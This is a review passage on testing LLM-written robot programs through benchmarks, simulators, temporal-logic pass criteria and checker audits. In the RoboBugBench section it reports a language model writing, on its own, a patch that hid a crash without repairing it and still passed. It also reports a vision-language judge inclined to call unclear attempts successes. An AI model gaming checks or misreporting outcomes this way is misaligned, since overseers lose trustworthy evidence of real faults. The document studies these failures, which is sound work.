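A ROS 2 package must list the other packages it uses. ROSTrans takes this list from the reference translation, and the model cannot edit it. An answer therefore fails if it uses a valid package that the reference did not need, even though a developer could fix this by adding a line to the list.

The objection could affect many results. Missing modules, headers and message packages account for 1,110 failures, over a third of all attempts. Many of these answers would have failed anyway, because they called for ROS 1 packages with no direct replacement. But one of the paper's examples, `cv_bridge`, a package that converts camera images, also exists for ROS 2.

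Zhao and colleagues reply that the fixed files are a deliberate part of the task, because they stop an answer from weakening the tests. They also argue that the effect is limited, since one model eventually solved 49.1% of the tasks under the same restriction.

That figure comes from an experiment in which models could repair their code after seeing what went wrong when it ran. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 12 solved tasks to 32 after one round, 44 after two and 53 after three. GPT-5.5 went from 12 to 51 (47.2%). Qwen 3.5 Plus, a weaker model, improved mostly in the first round and stopped at 28.

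So a model could solve at least 53 tasks with the fixed files. This does not show how many first attempts would have passed with an editable dependency list, because a model that has seen the error message can work around the missing package. The 10.9% is best read as the success rate when the model cannot build its code, read the errors or edit the dependency list. Most developers would let the model do the first two.

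### Newer models, and tests from real projects

Models newer than these six are available, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. *Robo-SWE* has results for both from November 2026, but on different tasks. In each task, a coding agent has up to an hour to fix a reported problem in a copy of the repository from before the developers' fix, and it cannot see the tests that will grade its work.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest overall success rate, 56.5%. On the 103 ROS 2 tasks, the five main combinations of model and agent software succeeded in 39.8% to 50.8% of attempts. ROSTrans reported 49.1% for repaired code, but under quite different conditions. Running an answer there meant running the tests that decided its score, so the models had feedback from those tests.

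A fix in Robo-SWE counts only if it passes all the tests of two kinds. Tests that fail before the developers' fix and pass after it check whether the reported problem is gone, while tests that pass both before and after check whether the fix broke something else. Before release, the researchers ran the tests several times to remove unstable ones, and checked that an empty change scored 0 and the developers' fix scored 1. The empty change, which serves the same purpose as the stub in ROSTrans, exposed two tasks whose supposedly failing tests passed without any repair.

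The researchers also did not count a test as failing if it did not compile. New C++ tests often call a function that the fix introduces, and an agent cannot be expected to guess its name. This rule alone removed 96 ROS 2 candidates. An automated audit still found 26 tasks whose tests use a name that the problem report never mentions, so some correct fixes may fail.

ROSDevEval has smaller tasks: models write functions for 240 real ROS 2 programming problems, and the benchmark then builds each package and runs its test cases, according to Li and colleagues. It is suited to testing whether a model can fill in a function correctly. ROSTrans tests communication more extensively, because many of its tasks launch a node and exchange messages with it. Robo-SWE is closest to maintaining an existing robot, though its tests vary by project. In one task, the deciding test checks that the code for looking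 up a message type's definition raises the right error when the type's package is missing.

Robo-SWE also has few tasks that test whether a model could write the bottle program. Its ROS 2 part has 45 tasks on navigation and mobile robots but only four on manipulation and one on perception.

No test in these three benchmarks moves a physical robot or measures whether a robot's motion achieves a task. ROSTrans uses a simulator only where a package needs one to start, and Robo-SWE lists replaying repaired code in simulation as future work. RoboBugBench does drive a simulated robot. In the launch test for the bottle program, the stand-in arm reports reaching every target, including one inside the table.

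## Testing the robot's task behaviour in simulation

A *functional test* replaces the stand-in arm with a simulator, which computes how each command would change the robot and its surroundings. After the run, the test can check where the bottle is as well as which messages the program sent.

### The parts of a functional test

A functional test of the bottle program would have five parts:

1. A *world*, which here is the room, the table, the user and a model of the robot.
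2. *Starting states*, which place the movable things. The bottle might stand at the front of the table in one, at the back in another and be missing from a third. Many simulators pick starting states at random from a *seed*, a number that gives the same picks each time, so a developer can rerun a failed case.
3. The program, unchanged. Its calls to `detect_object` and `go_to_pose` now go to simulated versions of those primitives.
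4. An *execution trace*, the record of the episode. It can hold calls, arguments, results, positions and speeds.
5. A pass criterion, applied to the trace.

The starting states largely determine which faults the test can find. A test that tries fifty bottle positions but never an empty table would not trigger the crash that occurs in the bottle program when the bottle is missing. One failing episode can reveal a fault, but a few passing episodes are weak evidence that the program rarely fails.

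A detailed trace also helps locate the fault. Li and colleagues describe ASPIRE, a system in which a coding agent repairs robot programs. ASPIRE records the arguments, return value and status of every perception, planning and control call, along with camera images from before and after. In one case, a navigation target was within about 20 centimetres of a table edge, which triggered collision avoidance and a planning error. The trace showed which call had failed, and the agent wrote an approach routine that tries several angles.

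### "Always", "eventually" and the robustness margin

A pass criterion that looks only at where the bottle ends up would pass a robot that scraped along a wall on the way. *Temporal logic* is a notation for requirements on the whole trace. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) explain two versions of it in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*. The first, *linear temporal logic*, starts from statements that are true or false at each moment, such as "the hand holds the bottle". It joins them with "and" and "not", and adds operators for time:

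- "Always p" is true if p holds at every moment.
- "Eventually p" is true if p holds at some moment.
- "p until q" is true if q holds at some moment and p holds at every moment before it.

For the bottle program, one requirement could be that the bottle is eventually beside the user, and another that the program does not report a delivery until the bottle is there. The second would catch the error in which the program returns "bottle delivered" when the robot's hand is empty.

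Linear temporal logic describes infinite sequences, but a test episode has a time limit. In a test, "eventually" therefore means before that limit, so a correct but slow program can fail.

The second version, *signal temporal logic*, works with measured quantities and can include deadlines, such as "eventually, within 60 seconds". Because it compares numbers, it can also give a *robustness margin*, which measures by how much a trace satisfied a requirement (a positive margin) or broke it (a negative one).

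Take the requirement "always stay more than 0.3 metres from obstacles", and let d(t) be the distance from the robot's base to the nearest obstacle at time t. The margin at each moment is d(t) − 0.3. One bad moment is enough to break an "always" requirement, so the margin of the whole trace is the minimum over time. Suppose the trace contains four samples:

| Sample | Distance d(t) | d(t) − 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
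| 1 | 0.90 m | 0.60 m |
| 2 | 0.50 m | 0.20 m |
| 3 | 0.34 m | 0.04 m |
| 4 | 0.60 m | 0.30 m |

The smallest value in the last column is 0.04 metres, so the robot met the requirement with 4 centimetres to spare.

One good moment is enough for "eventually", so its margin is the maximum over time. If the robot had to come within 0.5 metres of the user and its closest approach was 0.35 metres, the margin is 0.15 metres. Two requirements joined by "and" get the smaller of their margins, here 0.04 metres. (This works best if both are in the same unit. The smaller of a distance and a speed does not mean much.)

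A pass/fail result would be the same for this run as for one in which the robot never came within a metre of anything. The margin would differ, but it depends only on the moment when the robot is closest to an obstacle. A robot that passes close to one chair can therefore get the same margin as a robot that moves close to furniture for a whole minute.

### What happens between the samples

Suppose the samples in the table are one second apart and the base can move at up to 0.5 metres per second. Between the second and third samples, the robot could have driven to within 0.17 metres of an obstacle and backed off to 0.34 metres by the third. The true margin would then be −0.13 metres, but the trace would contain the same four distances. A short bump against a table leg could also go unrecorded.

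*Robust Sampling for MITL Specifications* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2007) shows when a requirement checked only at sampled times also holds between them. The sampled margin must be larger than the most the signal can change in one sampling step, and any deadlines in the requirement must meet some conditions. A smaller positive margin does not guarantee that the requirement holds between samples.

In one of their examples, a signal changes by at most 3 units per second and the samples are 0.2 seconds apart, so it can move by 0.6 between samples, and its margin of 0.74 is enough. The robot's margin of 0.04 metres is too small, because its distance can change by 0.5 metres in one step. At the same speed, the samples would have to be less than 0.08 seconds apart, and the margin might well be smaller with the extra samples. If a person can walk towards the robot, the calculation has to include the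 person's speed too.

### Four kinds of simulator

The same program and pass criterion can give different results in different simulators, because simulators differ in what they work out:

| Simulator | What it works out | Faults it can expose | Faults it cannot expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | Which room the robot is in, what it holds and who answers | Steps in the wrong order, missed rooms, impossible actions | Faults in geometry, contact or motion |
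| Physics | Movement, contact and sensor readings | Collisions, missed grasps, getting stuck | Faults that depend on effects missing from its model |
| Manufacturer's virtual controller | How the controller software would carry out the program in a modelled work cell | Unreachable targets, joint limits, controller errors | Faults that depend on equipment or materials missing from the cell model |
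| Language-model prediction | A description of what the program would probably do | Missing steps, wrong distances or directions | Mistakes that the predicting model also makes |

### Rooms, objects and people: RoboEval

A symbolic simulator keeps a list of facts and updates them as the program runs. For example, the command `go_to("kitchen")` simply changes the robot's recorded location to the kitchen. Hu, Lucchetti and colleagues (2023) built such a simulator for RoboEval, the benchmark they introduced in *Deploying and Evaluating LLMs to Program Service Mobile Robots*.

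A RoboEval program can call eight primitives. It can get the robot's current location, list the rooms, check whether an object is in the room, go to a room, ask a person a multiple-choice question, say something, pick up an object, and put down an object. A starting state lists the rooms, the objects, the people and the answers those people will give. The trace is the sequence of calls with their arguments.

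One task is to go to Alice's office and tell her to meet the user in the lobby if she would like to have lunch now. It needs at least two starting states:

- In one, Alice says yes. The trace must contain a visit to the office, then a question about lunch, then a message about meeting.
- In the other, she says no. The trace must contain the visit and the question, but no message about meeting after them.

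A program that gives Alice the message no matter what she answers would pass the first check and fail the second. A single formula in linear temporal logic can cover both cases, but Hu and colleagues found such formulas tedious and easy to get wrong, so they created a smaller language and wrote one check for each starting state.

Checking only the program's final answer is not enough for many of these tasks. If the user asks how many conference rooms have no markers, a program could answer "two" without moving the robot and happen to be right. RoboEval also checks that the robot visited the rooms.

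The benchmark has 16 tasks, each with five wordings, which makes 80 prompts. Hu and colleagues had each of five models write 50 programs per prompt, and sorted the failures into three classes:

- *Python errors* are syntax errors, crashes and programs that never finish.
- *Robot execution errors* are impossible actions, such as going to a room that does not exist, picking up a second object with a full hand or asking a question where there is nobody to answer.
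- *Task completion errors* occur when the program runs and every action is possible, but the trace fails a check.

The model scores are now out of date. GPT-4, the best of the five models, wrote no correct program for one of the 80 prompts, and StarCoder, an open model for code, wrote none for 39. The most common fault still illustrates how the simulator works. Many tasks ended with "Come back and tell me…", which requires the program to store the robot's location before the robot leaves. Programs often didn't do this, and some then used an invented location for the return. In a task about a grilled cheese sandwich, some sent the robot to a kitchen that the prompt never mentioned.

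This omission can cause any of the three classes of failure. A program crashes if it uses a variable it never set, attempts an impossible action if it tries to return to a room that does not exist, and fails the task check if it reports from the wrong room. The problem did not occur in tasks that named the place, as in "return to the mail room".

Changing "ask" to "inquire" in a task's wording also seemed to stop some code models from calling the `ask` primitive. A test with only one wording per task would have missed this.

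Hu and colleagues also used the simulator to screen programs before they reached a robot. Because nobody knows in advance where people and objects will be, they kept the known rooms fixed, randomized the people, movable objects and answers, and ran each program five times. If any run produced a Python error or a robot execution error, the model wrote a new program. All five models improved, and allowing more retries improved them further.

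The filter cannot detect task completion errors, because a user's new request does not come with a check for whether the program completed it. A program that visits the wrong offices without crashing would pass the filter.

RoboEval also cannot test geometry. Its `pick("bottle")` takes no coordinates, so the bottle program's mix-up between camera and base positions could not occur there. Its simulated robot never slips, misses or blocks its own way.

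People still have to write the checks for every task. Van der Vleuten, Mathur and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *EnvTrace* by comparing a program's trace with that of a reference program. Their system tests code for the motors, heaters and detectors at a synchrotron, a source of very intense X-rays. The simulator copies the instruments' interfaces and tracks motor positions, but does not model the detailed physics.

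In most tests, 80% of the EnvTrace score depends on whether the right settings change to the right values in the right order, and 20% on timing. If the experiment involves heating, the settings count for 60%, and timing and temperature for 20% each.

Comparison with a reference can penalise a correct program that works differently. If the request is to measure every 20°C on the way to 200°C, a program could set the final temperature once and measure at each multiple of 20°C, or set each temperature in turn. The two approaches produce different traces, which is one reason van der Vleuten and colleagues give timing and temperature less weight. The same problem would arise if a robot drove round a table on the opposite side from the reference.

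### Wheels and obstacles: tests in a physics simulator

A physics simulator calculates the robot's movements and contacts in small time steps. Running the bottle program in one would reveal that its coordinates are wrong without anyone having to work out the right ones. The arm would go to the point beside the robot, the fingers would close on air and the bottle would still be on the table at the end. Unlike the launch test, this test needs only a rule about where the bottle should end up. However, a missed grasp does not reveal its cause.

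*Test-Driven Agentic Framework for Reliable Robot Controller* (Tripathi, Akbarian Bafghi and Raissi, 2026) gives a full example of testing task behaviour in simulation. A language model writes a Python controller that must drive a two-wheeled robot past fixed obstacles to a goal. Tests written in pytest, a common Python testing tool, then check the controller.

The first experiments used flat maps and a robot with simulated ultrasonic sensors. Software turned a picture of a map into a grid of free and occupied cells, thickened the obstacles to allow for the robot's size, and confirmed that a route existed. The second experiments used a small robot called the e-puck in Webots, a 3D physics simulator. Every 32 milliseconds, the robot's controller read its infrared distance sensors and set the speeds of its two wheels.

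The tests fall into three groups. Static tests check that the required functions exist and that the code does not use banned libraries. Component tests check single parts, such as whether the planned path is connected and keeps out of obstacles. End-to-end tests run the whole controller. On the flat maps, these had two main thresholds:

- Within 400 steps, the robot's closest distance to the goal must fall to 70% of the starting distance or less.
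- Within 2,500 steps, the robot must come within 20 pixels of the goal without any collision.

If a controller failed, a second model, GPT-4o, received the test report and edited the code once. If the edited version also failed, GPT-4o added rules to the prompt and the first model wrote a new controller. Each such round was one iteration, and a run ended at the first pass or after 20 iterations. There were five runs per model:

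| Model writing the controller | Flat maps: runs that passed in the first iteration | Flat maps: all five had passed by iteration | Webots: runs that passed in the first iteration | Webots: all five had passed by iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 15 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 2 |

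Every run eventually passed. The success rates Tripathi and colleagues report, such as 45% for GPT-5.2 on the flat maps, are percentages of iterations rather than runs. Each run stopped at its first pass, so 45% means five passes in 11 iterations. With five runs per model, the differences between the stronger models mean little.

In one run with GPT-5.2, the controller had the kind of fault that appears only when the code is executed. The first version avoided every obstacle but never came closer than 102.5 pixels to the goal. The edited controller did worse. In the progress test, the robot started 222.4 pixels from the goal and needed to get within about 156, but it came no closer than 209.6. The robot was getting stuck, so GPT-4o added several rules to the prompt, including one that starts a 40-step manoeuvre if the robot has made no progress for 25 steps. The next controller still used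 a banned library, but it passed after one more edit.

The Webots results were mostly better than those on the flat maps. Tripathi and colleagues attribute this to the simulator's description of the world, which left fewer things unknown. That description also makes the test easier than the real task. They prompted the model to use the robot's exact position and heading from the simulator, and to read the obstacles from the file that defines the world. A real e-puck would have to estimate its position, so these tests cannot find faults in how the code does that.

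The tests also used only one Webots world, and its obstacles never moved. A controller that happened to suit this layout could pass and then fail in another room. Varying the layout would be the obvious next step.

The trace may also be unreliable, because the end-to-end tests check positions, speeds and collision counts returned by the controller's own simulation loop. If the test result depends only on those numbers, a controller that miscounts its collisions could pass. Reading the values directly from the simulator would be safer.

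Tripathi and colleagues describe a controller that passes their tests as "ready to deploy", but they did not try one on a physical robot. They also used the same tests to guide each controller's repair and to evaluate it, so a pass is weaker evidence than it would be on new tests.

### The manufacturer's own controller: ABB RobotStudio

A general physics simulator usually turns a target into joint movements in its own way, which may differ from how a factory arm does it. Some manufacturers therefore provide a *virtual controller*, which runs programs written in the robot's own language on an ordinary computer. ABB's language, for example, is RAPID, and its simulation software is RobotStudio.

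In *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) connected a language model to RobotStudio through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to give language models access to other software. The model could upload a RAPID program, run it, and read the controller's error log, the joint angles, the electrical signals and the positions of objects in the scene.

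Each program first went through two checks on its text. A structural check confirmed that it was a complete RAPID module with no unfilled placeholders. A semantic check looked for the tools, objects, signals and movements the user had asked for.

When a model wrote five modules without any reference material, all five were complete, but only one passed a check of its content. The other four had faults such as invented instructions. Given ABB's manual and 106 working examples from a vehicle manufacturer, the model wrote 21 modules that all passed the structural check. The researchers recorded a semantic review for ten modules and flagged four for problems including missing tools and excessive speed.

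The simulator then revealed faults that these checks had not caught. In the first case, an arm with a suction cup moved boxes from a conveyor to a pallet. The program released each box with the tool 40 millimetres above the top of a standard orange box, which was 100 millimetres high. It used the same height for a green box that was 200 millimetres high, so the tool was 60 millimetres below the top of the green box, and the box did not come off. The correct offset was 140 millimetres, the original 40 plus the 100 millimetres of extra height.

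The RAPID code was valid and the arm could reach every target. The pass criterion caught the fault because it required the box in the simulated scene to stop moving with the tool and stay close to its intended place on the pallet. A criterion that checked only whether the program had switched off the suction would have missed the fault.

RobotStudio showed which number in the program was wrong, but the failure would probably have looked different on hardware. A real suction cup cannot be 60 millimetres inside a solid box, so the arm would have pressed down on the box or stopped with an error.

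The second case was a pyramid of 14 boxes. The orange version succeeded on the first attempt, after the model had read the size of the boxes from the scene. The green version used taller boxes and a pallet on the other side, and it took several attempts:

1. The first two attempts failed because some of the targets were out of the arm's reach.
2. After a change to the base position and approach height, the third attempt placed six boxes. Then the controller reported that the fifth axis, one of the joints that turn the wrist, was out of range.
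3. The final version placed all 14.

The wrist fault came from how the arm returned home between boxes. The program used an instruction that sends every joint to a stored angle, which was about 112 degrees for the fifth axis. Over repeated cycles, the wrist ended up where the next movement would take it past its limit. The corrected program first brought the fifth axis close to zero, then used an instruction that let the controller choose the joint angles for the home position.

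A test with one box would have missed this fault, because the first six boxes went well. For repetitive jobs, an episode has to include enough repetitions for small changes in the arm's posture to build up.

The evidence comes from a handful of cases in one simulated robot cell. People built that cell beforehand, decided when to run the corrected programs and confirmed the final results. The study did not include the separate safety controller that a real cell would have.

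A virtual controller also helps only if whoever is fixing the program can use its output. Li and colleagues cite a case study at a company that programs ABB robots, in which four engineers tried a coding agent. They finished 4 of 21 tasks in time with the agent and 14 of 21 without it. Among other complaints, they missed seeing the robot move in the virtual station.

### A language model instead of a simulator

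Building a simulated world takes work, and some programs take a long time to run. Wang, Rong and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid both problems in *LLM-Driven Corrective Robot Operation Code Generation with Static Text-Based Simulation*. They had a language model read the code and describe what the robot would do, without running anything. For example, a program that watches an area for 15 minutes could be tested in less time than that.

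In this method, a language model first writes the program. It then goes through the code and describes the robot's behaviour in a paragraph such as "The drone flies 10 meters up". The prompt for this step lists the available functions, the directions of the axes and some worked examples. Next, the model compares the description with the task and lists any differences. The list goes back to the first step, and the cycle repeats until the model finds no differences or the attempts run out.

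Most of the tests used drones. The 20 tasks, such as flying a geometric pattern, took 6 to 19 actions each. To check the predictions, Wang and colleagues wrote a correct program for every task and compared the model's descriptions with the movements in two simulators, AirSim and Gazebo with the PX4 flight controller. OpenAI's o3-mini accurately described 97.5% of the programs, and o4-mini all of them.

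These figures cover only correct programs. A model that assumes code does what it seems meant to do would score well on them, yet it would be useless for finding faults. A second experiment is more informative, because it added programs with at least one wrong action. It measured how often the final comparison reached the right verdict, with predicted descriptions and with descriptions from a real simulator:

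| Model | Description | Right verdict on correct programs | Right verdict on faulty programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Predicted | 91.7% | 90.0% |
| o3-mini | From a simulator | 90.0% | 91.7% |
| o4-mini | Predicted | 93.3% | 91.7% |
| o4-mini | From a simulator | 93.3% | 93.3% |

With predicted descriptions, the method either accepted the faulty program or did not explain its fault correctly in 8.3% to 10% of cases. It did almost as badly with descriptions from a real simulator, so most of the errors probably came from comparing the description with the task rather than from the predictions.

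Going through the code step by step seems to matter. When a model simply read the code and judged whether it matched the task, the final programs succeeded in 25% to 55% of cases. With predicted descriptions, they succeeded in 85% to 93.3%, about the same as with a real simulator. The method also succeeded 87.5% of the time on eight driving tasks with a small wheeled robot.

The main risk is that the model predicting the outcome will make the same mistake as the model that wrote the program. If a model assumes that `detect_object` returns a position measured from the robot's base, it will write the faulty bottle program. When it then reads the code, it will probably make the same assumption and describe the hand moving to a point above the bottle. Li and colleagues say that someone has to show that a learned predictor agrees with real execution, especially if it shares assumptions with the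 program's author.

The published prompt contains an error of this kind. It defines positive Y as east, but in one of its worked examples the drone's Y coordinate increases by 5 metres and the sample answer describes a flight of 5 metres west. A later move in the opposite direction is described as a flight east. AirSim or Gazebo would have moved the drone the right way, because neither depends on the wording of the prompt.

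The drone tasks also involved little besides position and heading. The AirSim tests took place in open airspace, where the outcome follows from adding up distances and turns. Wang and colleagues cite research in which language models simulating text games made errors when a step needed arithmetic, common sense or scientific knowledge. Whether two fingers will hold a wet bottle depends on its shape, its weight and the friction of the surface, none of which are in the program's text.

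## Errors in the pass criteria themselves

A robot that never moves always satisfies the criterion "no collision". Tuzikov encountered this problem while building RoboBugBench. In an early version, "no collision" was the only criterion for 10 of the 15 defects. He predicted that a patch could pass by suppressing the crash and leaving the defect in place, then wrote patches to test this. One passed even though the robot travelled only 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres. A language model later wrote the same kind of patch on its own, and it passed in all five episodes.

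A *false accept* occurs when a pass criterion passes a faulty program. That program can then end up on a real robot, whereas a false reject mostly wastes the time of whoever looks for a fault that isn't there.

Requiring the robot to reach a goal would stop a patch from passing by making the robot stand still, but a bad patch can break other things, for example by refusing every change to the robot's settings. RoboBugBench therefore splits its criteria the way Robo-SWE splits its tests, though Tuzikov had to write the criteria himself. A patch must satisfy the *fail-to-pass* criteria, which the faulty program fails, without breaking the *pass-to-pass* criteria, which the faulty program already satisfies. If the robot could reach an ordinary goal before the patch, it must also reach it afterwards, so a patch that stops the robot from moving fails.

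### RoboBugBench

The benchmark, published in October 2026, takes its 33 defects from Nav2, a widely used navigation system for ROS 2. About half are failures to check an input, such as a setting changed to zero while the robot is running. Tuzikov simulated the faulty and repaired versions about 1,500 times in all and kept only defects for which the two behaved differently. He withdrew five candidates, including some where mission timing had caused the difference.

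Each model got a one-line summary of the failure and the full text of the files that the known fix changes. It had one attempt and could not run anything. The grader compiled the patch into Nav2 and drove a robot in the Gazebo simulator on two missions, one that triggers the defect and a control that uses the same code normally. A typical defect had five criteria for each mission, such as distance to the goal, collisions, speed and whether every process keeps running. Each mission ran for three episodes, and a criterion was met only if it held in all three.

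Claude Fable 5 repaired 12 defects (36.4%), Claude Opus 5 repaired 10 (30.3%) and Claude Sonnet 5 repaired 8 (24.2%). These differences are too small to rank the models. Of the 99 patches, 66 compiled and ran, but the robot still failed its mission. No patch fixed its defect by breaking something that had worked before, such as by keeping the robot stationary.

Requiring all three episodes to pass causes some false rejects. If a correct patch passes each episode independently with probability q, it passes all three with probability q³. At q = 0.9, q³ is 0.73, so the rule would reject 27% of such patches. A two-out-of-three rule would reject fewer than 3% of them, but it would also accept half of the patches that work only half the time, while the three-out-of-three rule would accept one in eight.

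### Eleven patches that only hid the fault

Tuzikov also tested the pass criteria, because the repair rates depend on them. Compared with labels assigned without reference to the criteria, the verdicts included 1 false reject in 6 and 2 false accepts in 8. An earlier version had a false-reject rate of 43.8%, caused by a fault in the grading software.

He then tried to write bad patches that would meet the criteria. For each of the 11 defects then in the benchmark, he wrote a counterfeit patch that suppressed the failure without repairing the defect. For example, if a node crashes when someone sets a parameter to zero, a counterfeit can make the node ignore every change to that parameter. As a control, he also wrote five correct fixes that differed from the known ones.

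All 11 counterfeits passed, and so did all five correct fixes. Tests on the correct fixes alone would have made the criteria look perfect, but a grader that accepts everything would also pass all five. The counterfeits are also much harder to catch than the do-nothing stubs that Zhao and colleagues ran against the ROSTrans tests, because most of a counterfeit program still works.

The original rule checks whether each episode's measurements fall within a tolerance band around those of the known fix. Tuzikov rescored the same episodes with the Mann–Whitney test, which compares whole sets of episodes. It pools and ranks the values from the patch and the known fix, then calculates how likely a difference in ranks at least as large as the observed one would be if both sets came from the same distribution. The patch fails if any measured quantity differs at the chosen significance level, after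 a correction for the number of quantities.

| Rule | Counterfeits rejected | Correct fixes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original tolerance bands | 0 of 11 | 0 of 5 |
| Distributions, level 0.001 | 1 of 11 | 0 of 5 |
| Distributions, level 0.01 | 4 of 11 | 0 of 5 |
| Distributions, level 0.05 | 7 of 11 | 1 of 5 |

At level 0.01, the new rule caught four counterfeits and rejected none of the five correct fixes. Five is a very small sample, though. A rule that wrongly rejected 30% of correct fixes would still accept all five about one time in six. The new rule also measures similarity to the known fix, so it could reject a correct patch that makes the robot drive differently.

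Tuzikov kept the original rule for the published results, so an unknown number of the 30 successful repairs may only hide the failure. He wrote the counterfeits knowing the defects and the criteria, but the models were not given the thresholds and had no particular reason to cheat.

### Two programs with the same record

At least four counterfeits passed every rule in the table. A better rule might catch some of them, but there is a limit to what any rule can catch.

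An execution trace records only part of what happens in an episode, and may omit, for example, the values of variables inside the program. A pass criterion's verdict depends only on the trace. If a correct program and a faulty one produce the same trace, any criterion will give both the same verdict, so one of the two verdicts will be wrong.

The argument also holds when traces vary between episodes. If the correct and faulty programs are equally likely to produce any given trace, any rule accepts both equally often. A rule that accepts the correct program 95% of the time also accepts the faulty one 95% of the time, and a stricter rule lowers both rates equally. Running more episodes doesn't help, and neither does a robustness margin, because it is computed from the same trace.

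Suppose two versions of the bottle program differ only in how hard the gripper squeezes, and the bottle slips out of the weaker grip. If the trace records only the hand's position and the open and close commands, the two versions look identical. Recording the gap between the fingers or the position of the bottle would distinguish them.

One of Tuzikov's counterfeits survived this way. The node that estimates the robot's position on the map keeps many guesses and periodically redraws them. The defect was that setting the interval between redraws to zero made the node divide by zero. The counterfeit accepted a new interval and reported success, but stored the number in a variable that nothing reads. On the control mission, the node kept redrawing at every update instead of every fourth, but the robot drove no differently. To catch this, the grader would have needed to record which interval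 the node was actually using.

Comparing log messages seemed to expose six of the 11 counterfeits, but mostly because Tuzikov had worded their warnings differently from those in the known fixes. Copying the wording would have removed the difference.

A change to the test system once cut off the robot's measurements, and for about a day the values recorded in every episode were all zeros. Two checks on the system still passed because they used only the logs. The system now confirms that the measurements vary before using them.

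### Success checks for simulated arms

In the main benchmarks for simulated robot arms, each task has a hand-written success check that reads exact object positions from the simulator. Neural networks controlled the arms in the audits below, but a check that reads only the state of the scene would produce the same errors if a generated program controlled them.

In *Faster and Better?*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined seven such benchmarks and reported 22 bugs and four design limitations. They define a bug as a mismatch between the implementation and the intended task. For example, one instruction was to put a shoe on a mat, but the check also required the toe to point a certain way. Accepting either direction raised one network's success rate from 65% to 74%. In another benchmark, the instruction was to turn on a stove, but the check required the stove to be off. In a third, the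 robot had to clear one counter and fill another, but both could be the same counter, so the task could count as done before the robot moved.

The audit also found checks that accept dropped objects. Chen and colleagues class these as design limitations, because the code worked as written. In one task, an attempt passed as soon as a juice carton left the fridge, even if the robot had dropped it. In another, which was to pick up bottles and drop them into a bin, one network knocked a bottle off the table and it rolled into the accepted region. The researchers then required the gripper to have been above the bin in the quarter of a second before the bottle arrived, and this network's score fell from 28% to 22%. Someone who only wanted the bottle in the bin might prefer the original check, but the instruction said to pick the bottle up.

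Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, searched for such errors more systematically in three benchmarks. A language model read each task's instruction and the code of its check, and proposed situations in which the check's result would not match the instruction. It then built those situations in the simulator and ran the unmodified check. A second model, which never saw the code, judged from pictures of the scene whether the robot had done the task. The search covered 142 tasks and found 61 defects in 49 of them, and two people confirmed every defect.

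| What is wrong with the check | Example | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| It leaves out a condition | "Shake the bottle" passes once the robot has lifted it | 17 | 0 |
| It adds a condition | A digit 8 fails after a half turn, although it looks the same | 0 | 15 |
| It reads an indirect signal | An object counts as released when the gripper gets the command to open | 10 | 6 |
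| It accepts too large a region | A straw lying across the rim counts as inside the cup | 10 | 0 |
| It gives its verdict too early | A stack of blocks passes while it is toppling | 3 | 0 |

Benchmark developers often test a check by confirming that a scripted demonstration passes. This tests only one way of succeeding and no failures, so it could not have exposed most of these defects.

Relying on an indirect signal is the easiest mistake to make with a program like the bottle program, because its trace contains gripper commands. In one case, the check passed while the arm was still holding a computer mouse 21 centimetres above its stand. This happened on the first simulation step after the command to open, when the fingers were still closed, and the benchmark ended the episode there. The same kind of check rejected a cup standing on its coaster, because the gripper had opened to 0.7 on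 a scale where the check required more than 0.8.

Song and colleagues repaired the checks by measuring contact forces instead of commands, matching the conditions to the instructions, and requiring success to last for one second. They then scored the same episodes with the old and new checks. Over all 50 tasks of one benchmark, between 3.1% and 5.6% of the verdicts changed, depending on the network. The largest change was 9.1%, but that was 10 of 110 episodes, on tasks chosen because their checks had defects. The networks' ranking stayed the same in every benchmark.

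Errors on single tasks can be much larger than those averages. On "click bell", all of one network's credited successes were reclassified as failures because its gripper had always stopped above the bell. Someone testing one generated program on one task relies on that task's check alone, so the accuracy of the other 49 doesn't help.

A correct check can also give the wrong result if the simulator gets the physics wrong. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced one such error to a fixed threshold in a physics engine. The engine reported that an object overlapped the thin wall of its container by about two centimetres when they were not touching. It corrected the supposed overlap in a single step, which threw the object out at several metres per second. The benchmark recorded a failure even though the robot had put the object in the right place.

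### Judging from camera images

A real robot has no simulator to supply exact positions, so success has to be judged another way. In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) reviewed about 150 methods and sorted them by the source of the judgment: people, rules written in advance, trained models, and signals from inside the model that controls the robot, such as its uncertainty. They found that cheaper and faster judgments usually give less information about the task. People can judge almost any task but are slow and expensive. Reapplying a rule costs almost nothing, but the rule only works if it describes the task correctly and gets accurate measurements.

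Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, are a popular compromise. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 of them on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of which used real robots. Each model received the instruction and the recording and had to decide whether the attempt succeeded.

The score was *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of successes judged correctly and the share of failures judged correctly. Guessing gives 0.5. Ordinary accuracy can be very misleading here. One model trained to detect robot failures had a published accuracy of 80.6%, but about 80% of its test set was failures, so calling nearly everything a failure was enough for a good score. On FailBench's recordings from the same source, the model judged all 30 failures correctly but also called 28 of the 30 successes failures. Its balanced accuracy was (1.00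 + 0.07) / 2, or about 0.53.

The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, meaning roughly one in four of its verdicts was wrong. Newer models may do better. On assembly tasks, where success depends on small parts fitting together, no model exceeded 0.60. The models did best when the outcome was obvious from which object had moved.

Navasardyan and colleagues also read some of one model's reasoning and noticed that it tended to choose "success" when the images were unclear. In one recording, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but the model wrote that the apple was clearly visible in the bowl. They read only a small share of the errors, and did so informally, but Li and colleagues also cite evidence of this tendency. One model judged 61 of 101 failed simulated runs to be successes, and another model's errors were all false accepts.

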